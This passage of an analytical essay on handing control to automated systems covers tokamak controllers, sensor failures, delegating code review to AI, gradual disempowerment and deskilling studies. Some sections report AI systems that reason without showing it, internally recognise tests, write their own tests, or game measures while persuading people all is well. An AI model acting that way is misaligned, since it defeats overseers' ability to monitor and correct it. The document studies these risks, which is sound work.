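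In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) ran a harder test of this, also in simulation. They trained a network to regulate a plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, by adjusting the plasma's current, elongation and heating power every half-second. They then changed the simulated physics, including how heat spreads through the plasma and how much of the heating beam the plasma absorbs. They report that the same network kept robust control without retraining.

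People can also impose hard limits. Choi and colleagues' network cannot change the heating power by more than 5 megawatts in one step or raise it above 100 megawatts. Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a power station should treat any state outside a strictly defined normal range as a failure and switch to its protection systems. Engineers would not have to know why the plasma had left that range.

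A limit that works by stopping the machine is useful only if stopping it is reasonably safe. Someone with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours, and suddenly ending a scheme to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight could also do great harm.

### Where feedback is not enough

The most obvious weakness of feedback is its reliance on sensors. If the gauge in the tank reads b centimetres too low, the controller will bring the reading to the target and leave the real level b centimetres too high. Choi and colleagues tested this by adding an offset to the energy measurement that their network receives. They judge that the network responded appropriately by adjusting the plasma to bring the reading back towards the target. Feedback should do this, but it moves the true energy away from the target.

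A fault like this destroyed the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri in December 2005. The pipes that held the level sensors had come loose, so the readings were too low and the pumps kept running after the reservoir was full. Backup probes should have stopped the pumps, but the probes were higher than the lowest part of the wall, so water flowed over the top without triggering them. The wall gave way, and more than 4 million cubic metres of water rushed down the mountain and swept away the house of a park superintendent, whose family of five survived. Staff had discovered the loose pipes that autumn and put off the repair, so they had the information that Wiener feared people would lack and enough time to use it.

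Rare conditions are hard to test for. Suppose a new controller succeeds in all ten of its test discharges, and that these were independent and alike. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because a controller that fails that often has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand discharges, engineers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. Even then, they would know little about how it behaves in conditions that never came up. When one of the early DIII-D networks ran with more heating than in its reference case, it kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

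Controllers that are completely predictable and work well when tested separately can also fail together. Suppose a pump wearer's glucose is 10 millimoles per litre and the target is 6. The pump delivers enough insulin to lower it by 4. The wearer, worried by the same reading, injects the same amount with a pen, and the pump cannot detect the injection. Glucose falls by 8, to 2, which is low enough to cause unconsciousness. In the tank, if n controllers each correct the whole gap at every step, the gap is multiplied by (1 − n). One controller closes the gap, two make the level swing above and below the target for ever, and with three the swing doubles at every step.

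Tokamak controllers share the same coils and heaters, so engineers often find that adjusting one plasma property disturbs another. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, raising the plasma current increases the stored energy but lowers the safety factor, a quantity used to judge stability. They gave a single network targets for both quantities so that it could coordinate its adjustments.

Feedback cannot correct a badly chosen goal. Wiener imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles. If the scoring rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine could earn a winning score while the country is destroyed. A less severe failure of this kind could happen at a dam. Software designed to earn as much as possible from electricity would keep the reservoir high, which would please its owners in ordinary years. People downstream would discover the mistake only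 when a flood came and the reservoir had no room for it. A more capable controller would not help them, because it would keep the reservoir full more reliably.

### Looking inside the machine

People could catch some of these failures earlier if they could see what a controller was computing while it ran. This is one aim of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The DIII-D network has only three layers, of 132, 256 and 18 units, but the largest language models have trillions of adjustable numbers.

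The AI company Anthropic long tried to explain such models fully by breaking a network into understandable parts and showing how these produce its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had turned to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand its models' misbehaviour and catch it as it happens. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

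Such work is becoming more necessary because an easier method is becoming less dependable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

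A newer method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly train one language model to turn a list of numbers from inside the model under study into a written description, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. A close match between the original and reconstructed numbers suggests that the description has kept much of the information. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although its output did not mention this.

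The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that a description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that directly inspect a model's internal activity.

The strongest challenge to Dyson's third law comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues that large networks are much less tangled than most researchers believed. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of the neuron responses had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons.

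Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if the percentages are right, someone who knows what every employee of a company does may still be unable to say how the company will behave in a crisis. But Wiener's argument requires only that people get a warning early enough to act on, not that they understand the system completely. When the machine is fast, only another machine can give that warning, so relying on monitors to keep up with one automated system is a further handover of control.

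## Why would people keep handing over control?

A company that uses one machine to monitor another usually does so because its staff cannot keep up and slowing the first machine down would cost money. Most handovers have an ordinary reason like this. It is harder to explain why people would keep handing over control after they began to worry about the consequences. The usual answer is that anyone who stops will fall behind competitors who continue.

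### From one better task to work nobody can check

Imagine a firm that sells accounting software and employs forty programmers. It subscribes to an AI system that writes routine code faster than they do, and the programmers read all of its code before customers get it. Right away, new features come out sooner and cost less, and the programmers are glad to be rid of the dullest work. At this stage, the firm could still cancel the subscription at any time.

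Its rival then starts losing customers and buys the same system. Now that both firms can write code quickly, the slow part of the job is reading it, so each looks for ways to read less. Nobody at either firm decides to give up checking the work, but managers let small changes through if they pass automated tests, and they stop replacing programmers who leave. A few years later a dozen people remain at each firm. They did not write most of the program, their skills may have faded, and they would need a month to read a week's changes. They can see whether the tests pass, but the AI system also wrote the tests.

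Game theorists call this kind of trap a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms each make a profit of 10 million a year while both keep enough programmers to read all their code. A firm that delegates the checking to automated systems saves 2 million a year in wages. It also takes 4 million a year in profit from a rival that has not delegated, because it can release features faster. But it loses 4 million a year through faults that nobody catches.

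| | Firm B keeps its checkers | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its checkers** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| **Firm A delegates** | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If firm B doesn't delegate, firm A earns 12 million by delegating instead of 10 million. If firm B does delegate, firm A earns 8 million by delegating instead of 6 million. Firm B faces the same choice, so both delegate and earn 8 million each, although both would have preferred the 10 million they had before.

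Let s be the saving, m the profit that moves between the firms and c the cost of undetected faults. A firm gains s + m − c by delegating, whatever its rival does, but when both delegate, each firm's profit changes by only s − c. The firms are trapped if

s < c < s + m.

If c is smaller than s, handing over control leaves both firms better off. If c is larger than s + m, neither has a reason to delegate. Managers can easily underestimate c, though, because the savings arrive this quarter, while the faults may take years to appear or may harm customers instead of the firm.

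The table leaves out the customers, who may pay lower prices, and the programmers who lose their jobs. It also leaves out ways to change the firms' incentives. For example, a fine of more than 2 million a year for skipping the checks would make it worthwhile for both firms to keep them. Some companies in this position ask for outside restraint. Anthropic wants the world to have a verifiable way to pause AI development before AI can build its own successors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This suggests that Anthropic expects to lose something if it pauses alone.

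### How much people had handed over by 2026

Software companies, especially those that build AI, have gone furthest in handing over control. The Next Web reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its production software, up from a few per cent in February 2025. One engineer there had not written a line of code in five months. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reports that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

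Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the results, according to EconoTimes in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a share similar to Anthropic's the same month, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, but his figure included code that people and models had written together.

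The change reaches well beyond these companies. Programmers use GitHub to store and share code, and they propose changes through pull requests, which someone can review before the changes take effect. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, opened more than 40 per cent of pull requests on the site in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

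These percentages are a poor measure of control, because an engineer who tells a model exactly what to build and reads the result has delegated little more than the typing. It matters more who directs the work. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Dunya News, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely without people. The share Claude led had been below 1 per cent in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on the same figures. One weakness of the estimate is that Claude models also studied the tasks and rated how far Claude had automated them.

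Checking has become the slow part of the job, as it did in the imaginary firm. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million work records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive, but total output rose by less than this would suggest. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. These firms were still paying people to check, and the extra work gives them a reason to look for a cheaper way to do it.

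Anthropic has already automated much of its own checking. IT之家 reports that its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. Another monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and a person sees about 50 of those. If people spent ten minutes on each flagged transcript, reading them all would take more than 400 full-time staff. Anthropic could hire them, but a rival that relied on automated review would have lower costs.

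Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (*AI in Science*, 2026). Nearly half used AI every day. Those who saved time saved almost seven hours a week on average and put most of it back into research. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it verifying the AI's output, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). These are the scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

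Some researchers seem to use AI because they feel they must. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 2025 survey in which 58 per cent of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Yet only 22 per cent of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Universities and funders reward speed and volume, and a scientist who doesn't use AI may publish less than colleagues who do. The figures could also simply mean that people like to save time even when the result is no better.

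Scientists also ask AI what to study, and who decides that matters more for control than who does the calculations. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a direction often asked ChatGPT to propose one, though those working on a specific question usually brought their own. Overall, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after only about a third of their requests. They may have checked other answers elsewhere, and not every answer needs checking.

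### When institutions no longer need people

Even if every firm delegated to automated systems, people could still control society through laws, votes and what they choose to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these means of control would weaken too, and uses its title as the name for the result.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, but not automatically. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it orders something monstrous, so many officials may refuse that the order cannot be carried out. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection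 is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

Governments funded mainly by oil need less from their citizens, and many are unusually unaccountable. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This rough comparison suggests that governments are more accountable when they need their people, and that strong institutions can partly make up for the loss of that need.

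The next claim is that AI could remove companies' and governments' need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others that machines couldn't do. If AI can learn the new tasks as quickly as people can, displaced workers have no other jobs to move to. Their wages fall, so companies have less reason to make what they want. The government can tax AI companies instead of workers and use software in place of clerks and perhaps police officers. People still vote and shop, but they have less money to spend and less power to influence decisions by refusing to work.

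AI would also make some existing faults worse. Suppose a video company earns more when teenagers stay up late watching. Today some employee may object, or the company may not be very good at keeping them watching. An AI system rewarded for viewing time would be better at it, and would not have the reasons to object that an employee with teenage children has.

These pressures reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for campaigns and lobbyists to obtain laws that make them richer. AI writes more and more of the stories people hear, and those stories affect what they buy and how they vote. At present people often use one institution to correct another, as when a newspaper exposes a minister or a court breaks up a monopoly. If people lose influence in all of them at about the same time, they can no longer use one to correct another. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that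 the loss could become "effectively irreversible", and that in the worst case people might be unable to secure even food and shelter.

As 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out, the loss could happen even if people succeeded in preventing AI systems from scheming against them.

Anyone who claims the handover is irreversible must explain why people could not take control back gradually while the systems kept running. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues helps explain this, because in the world they describe, whoever runs the systems would have no reason to offer people a way back, and people would have nothing to bargain with. Computer users, by contrast, escaped the operating systems that Weizenbaum considered unchangeable because other programmers wanted to write new ones for them.

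The least secure step in the argument is the one from weak influence to none. Pensioners and children do little paid work, yet most rich countries look after them and protect their property. A law that gave everyone a share in the profits of AI could likewise give people an income and a voice that did not depend on being useful. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, that children have parents who work, and that human judges and police enforce the laws protecting both. No historical case settles whether such a law would survive once machines did the enforcing.

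### Bad measures and short-sighted governments

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of human control, which he called "going out with a whimper". He argued that people can train machines by trial and error to improve anything they can measure quickly, such as the number of crimes that victims report. It is much harder to train them to make people safer, because a system can also lower the number of reports by discouraging victims from coming forward. As such systems grow more powerful, he predicted, they will get better at improving the numbers and at persuading people that all is well, and human reasoning will gradually lose its ability to compete with them. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the work of Kulveit and colleagues as further support for his prediction.

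In Christiano's scenario, people lose control because their machines pursue the wrong target. Wiener had the same worry, and Christiano extends it to a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may also lose the power to correct the target after they notice the mistake. Either problem could occur without the other. A government with full authority over its police software might never discover that victims had stopped reporting crimes. Or citizens might know this and have no way to make the government act.

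In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) blames short-sighted policy. Sahoo considers a future in which governments use artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, to allocate money. Information systems push vivid crises to the top of the news, so officials pay for relief and neglect prevention. An economist who could forecast the next financial collapse spends each month on a new emergency instead, and eventually leaves. Once a government has lost enough people like that, it can rebuild its expertise only through years of steady funding, which always looks less urgent than the latest crisis. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep pursuing the values officials originally gave them, even after the public's values have changed.

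In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the level needed for recovery in 15 to 20 years. Registers for contesting decisions, combined with rules that guarantee attention to serious but dull problems, delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. These dates come from equations Sahoo chose rather than from any government's record, so they illustrate the argument but do not test it. Sahoo also assumes that a rational institution will not pay for capacity it rarely uses, but many institutions do. Towns, for example, employ firefighters who spend much of their time waiting, because people have seen houses burn down. Sahoo's account is more plausible for dangers nobody has seen yet.

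### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account only ever makes things worse. People lose their jobs, money and influence, and hardly anyone resists, whereas in the past people usually have. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. Many of the workers whom AI threatens now are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than handloom weavers were.

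Jedlička also expects countries to diverge rather than follow a single worldwide slide, because Europe's labour laws and welfare states may soften the shock and the Chinese government can control deployment directly. Predictions can also change the outcome. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A warning about AI can work the other way, by alarming people enough to prevent what it predicts. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI, possibly before the technology has done what people fear.

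This is persuasive as a criticism of a forecast, because anyone who predicts a smooth decline over thirty years has to explain why there would be no strikes, elections or riots along the way. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect governments with AI-run surveillance and policing to contain it.

The objection does less damage to the mechanism, because most forms of resistance work only while the people resisting are needed. The Hollywood strike succeeded because the studios could not yet make films without writers. If they could, a strike might go on for years with little effect. So people have the most power to resist early in a handover, before the reasons to do so are obvious. The machine-breakers did not stop the looms, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived, that a gradual loss of control could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted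 it, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacks. A successful uprising might not be much better if it came late, as in *Erewhon*, where the rebels beat the machines but lost half the population.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, however well models perform in tests. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took about forty years. Hospitals and courts will likewise have to change their rules and retrain their staff before they can rely on AI for serious decisions. As this happens, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying, supervising and auditing what AI does, with people staying in charge.

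They also doubt that competition rewards recklessness, arguing that AI nobody can control makes too many mistakes to be worth using. In the payoff table, this means c is larger than s + m. Some cases fit this argument, such as that of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company under General Motors. Cruise lost its permit to operate in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis the following year. The company responsible suffered for the fault quickly, but a firm whose accounting software slowly fills with errors may not face similar consequences for years.

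Surveys support them on the speed of adoption outside software. In a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, 55 per cent of workers did not use AI for work even once a month (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026, *AI and Time at Work*). Another 9 per cent said it saved them eight hours a week or more, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps scientists less with laboratory work than with reading and analysis.

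The share of research that Claude led at Anthropic rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. Programmers can test software automatically and undo most mistakes, so software development was likely to change first. But banks, hospitals and water companies run on software, and some of the handover reaches them through the programs they buy, without their choosing it.

Slow adoption also does not prevent dependence. Electrification took decades, and no modern city could now manage without electricity. The extra time is valuable only if people use it to notice problems and keep alternatives open. Giving people the job of supervising does not by itself keep them in charge. The control techniques that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as audits, limits on what a system may do and automatic cut-offs, can work without anyone reading every decision, but they still need somebody who can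 tell when the limits are wrong.

### Would losing control be bad?

Some people would welcome the handover. Most of us have never controlled the water supply or interest rates, and we do not miss it. Elected politicians in many countries gave the power to set interest rates to independent central banks, because they knew they would be tempted to cut rates before elections. Inflation in many of those countries was lower and steadier for decades. If AI systems could run hospitals and courts more fairly than people do, insisting on human control would mean that some patients die and some innocent people go to prison who otherwise would not. On this view, we should judge a handover by how well people live under it. Ashby's point that delegating to a good regulator can increase control also supports this view.

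The case for handing over control is strong whenever people can take it back. Parliaments, for example, can change the law that made a central bank independent, and they can replace its governors. The benefits are less secure when a handover is irreversible. A system might serve people well for thirty years and then badly, because circumstances had changed or its designers had left something out, and the people living under it would be unable to correct it. They might also change their minds about what a good life is. A permanent handover would have to suit the values of people not yet born.

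Human institutions also make lasting mistakes, and waiting for a perfect guarantee harms people too. These are good reasons to hand over particular tasks now, but they do not justify giving up the means of taking those tasks back, unless keeping those means would do more harm than it could ever prevent.

In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm asks whether people should want control over AI. He notes that writers on AI tend to treat more control as better, although control over another person is usually wrong. He argues that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it becomes to want complete control over it, at least because of what the wish symbolizes. But self-control is widely considered a virtue, and control over some kinds of AI might count as an extension of it.

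Most of the systems in the thesis are nothing like people. A town that wants to control its water supply is governing itself, which is close to the kind of control Nyholm admires. His warning applies more strongly to the control some people could have over others. If a few officials or company owners kept full command of the machines everyone else depended on, humanity would not have lost control to AI, but most people would be living under the kind of control he thinks is wrong.

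## What happens to human skill and knowledge when machines do the work?

A town that uses software to run its water supply can return to manual control only if somebody still knows how to treat water. Psychologists were asking how automation affects such knowledge long before today's AI systems. Researchers can now also study this effect in doctors, students and programmers, who use AI for part of their work and can still do that work without it.

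### The operator who only watches

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where operators who had once controlled a process by hand now watched a computer do it. Engineers often automate because they think people are unreliable. But Bainbridge pointed out that engineers still leave operators with whatever tasks they don't know how to automate, and expect operators to take over when something goes wrong. Operators then have to do the hard work without the easy work that used to keep them in practice.

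An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and sends the temperature swinging around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored an automated process for years may have become a novice again. Such an operator may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

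Knowledge of the plant fades for similar reasons. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. A classroom course cannot replace that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over suddenly from a computer does not have that time.

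Bainbridge also thought that watching was a hard job. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on something that hardly ever changes for more than about half an hour. Managers may make operators write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The computer can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good basis for overruling it.

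At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Running it by hand would have kept them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in.

The early argument that automation erodes human skill was mostly reasoning, supported by a few earlier studies. It covers several kinds of loss, which need different remedies. A trained person's skill can fade, and a refresher course may be enough to restore it. A newcomer may never acquire the skill and will need a teacher. Or an organisation may lose everyone who could have taught it. Bainbridge was already worried about this in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring automated plants and later generations could not be expected to have their skills.

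### Do trained people get worse?

The best-known evidence that skill fades comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the picture live and mark anything suspicious on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software was introduced, they worked with it on some days and without it on others.

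In the three months before the software came, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without the software. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

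The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth in three months, which is alarming, but they may not have lost any skill. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is lower than their earlier unaided rate, though that difference could be chance. If they had only become worse at working alone, the software should have restored at least their earlier rate. The centres also became busier after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022. They took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which often happens when an unusually good spell ends. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the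 more dangerous kind, as before.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. This seems more likely than forgetting, since doctors with 28 years of experience can probably still recognize an adenoma. If they are right, many trials have overstated the software's benefit, because they compared aided examinations with unaided ones by doctors who had become used to help.

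If doctors' attention has only lapsed, it should return once the software is gone for good. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) later followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory test, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

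| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, in the same months | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not measured |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not measured | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the software, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14. By then they also had about a year and a half of extra practice, which could hide any harm from the software.

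Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, appearing while doctors switch between working with and without the software and disappearing once it is removed. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at a Japanese hospital for three years while half the examination rooms had the software. Detection without it did not decline, and it improved among doctors who started with high detection rates. The study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Still, these doctors also switched back and forth, and for much longer than the Polish doctors, so switching alone does not seem to explain the Polish decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

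Airline pilots have long worked with automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and two colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and fly the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

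Bainbridge expected skill at both thinking and handling the controls to fade, and the pilots' results support this more strongly for thinking. But Casner and colleagues had no test results from before these pilots used automation, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map.

### Do newcomers learn?

The evidence about newcomers is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI while learning. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran such an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others could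 also chat with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and a third group could use a guarded version of it. Teachers had given the guarded version the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to offer hints but never the whole answer.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI, and those with the guarded tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had AI, or about 27 points out of 100 instead of 32. The 17 per cent is an estimate, and the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent. The guarded tutor group did about as well as pupils without AI.

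Bastani and colleagues found that the ordinary chatbot's mistakes explained little of the harm to its users' results, even though it gave the right answer only about half the time. They put more of the harm down to pupils relying on it to solve problems for them, since the message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" Those pupils did not think they had learned less, and pupils with the guarded tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. People who overrate their ability will not see a reason to keep practising the work they hand over to machines.

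The exam came minutes after the practice and covered very similar problems. The experiment therefore shows that pupils learned less from a lesson, but it cannot show that they lost anything they already knew or that the difference lasted until the end of term.

Adults learning a new tool at work showed a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two small programs with Trio, an unfamiliar set of ready-made code for doing several things at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write both programs correctly on request. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Anthropic describes this as "17% lower" in its summary of the trial, but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. The AI group finished the programs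 only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. The imaginary accounting-software firm would need those skills if it wanted to check its AI system's work again.

Some people in the AI group learned much more than others. Four let the assistant do everything and scored 39 per cent on average. Seven asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and scored 65 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. They took only two and a half minutes longer than the four who delegated. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with, so the results don't show that people can avoid the harm by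 asking better questions.

Another weakness of the trial is that six people in the group without AI had perfect scores on a preliminary quiz about related ideas, compared with only three in the AI group. Spending 35 minutes with an unfamiliar tool is also very different from learning a trade. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years.

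Another experiment found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes let some students use an AI assistant while they studied and then tested everyone without it. The students who had used AI did better, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, reports 211 participants and a gain of 0.27 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to about the 61st percentile. More of the AI group broke the rules of the first test, but a smaller gain remained when Contractor and Reyes excluded the rule-breakers. Students who had asked the assistant to explain ideas kept their gains once it was gone, while those who had asked it to write text lost them.

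The same review describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's work while they had it but made their work worse afterwards. The harm would move an average person down to about the 34th percentile, and it occurred mostly in people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In another trial, 117 people wrote better essays with ChatGPT but learned no more or less than the others.

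The larger studies are also hard to interpret because people chose for themselves whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, against 3.86 for people who had not asked. The help may have held them back, or weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records looked more like AI use improved more slowly, but there was no such link among users who had qualified for two elite programming contests. The paper's explanation is that contests without AI select for people who use it to support their practice rather than to avoid practising.

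There is good evidence that newcomers can learn less when they use AI, but AI does not always have this effect. The comparison between the two Turkish chatbots is especially valuable because the pupils did not choose which one they used, so the difference in exam results must come from the tools. We cannot tell which safeguard helped, because the guarded tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions. None of these experiments lasted longer than a school term, and most lasted about an hour. People who train with a machine for years may learn to compensate, or they may never discover what they cannot do.

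### When the teachers leave

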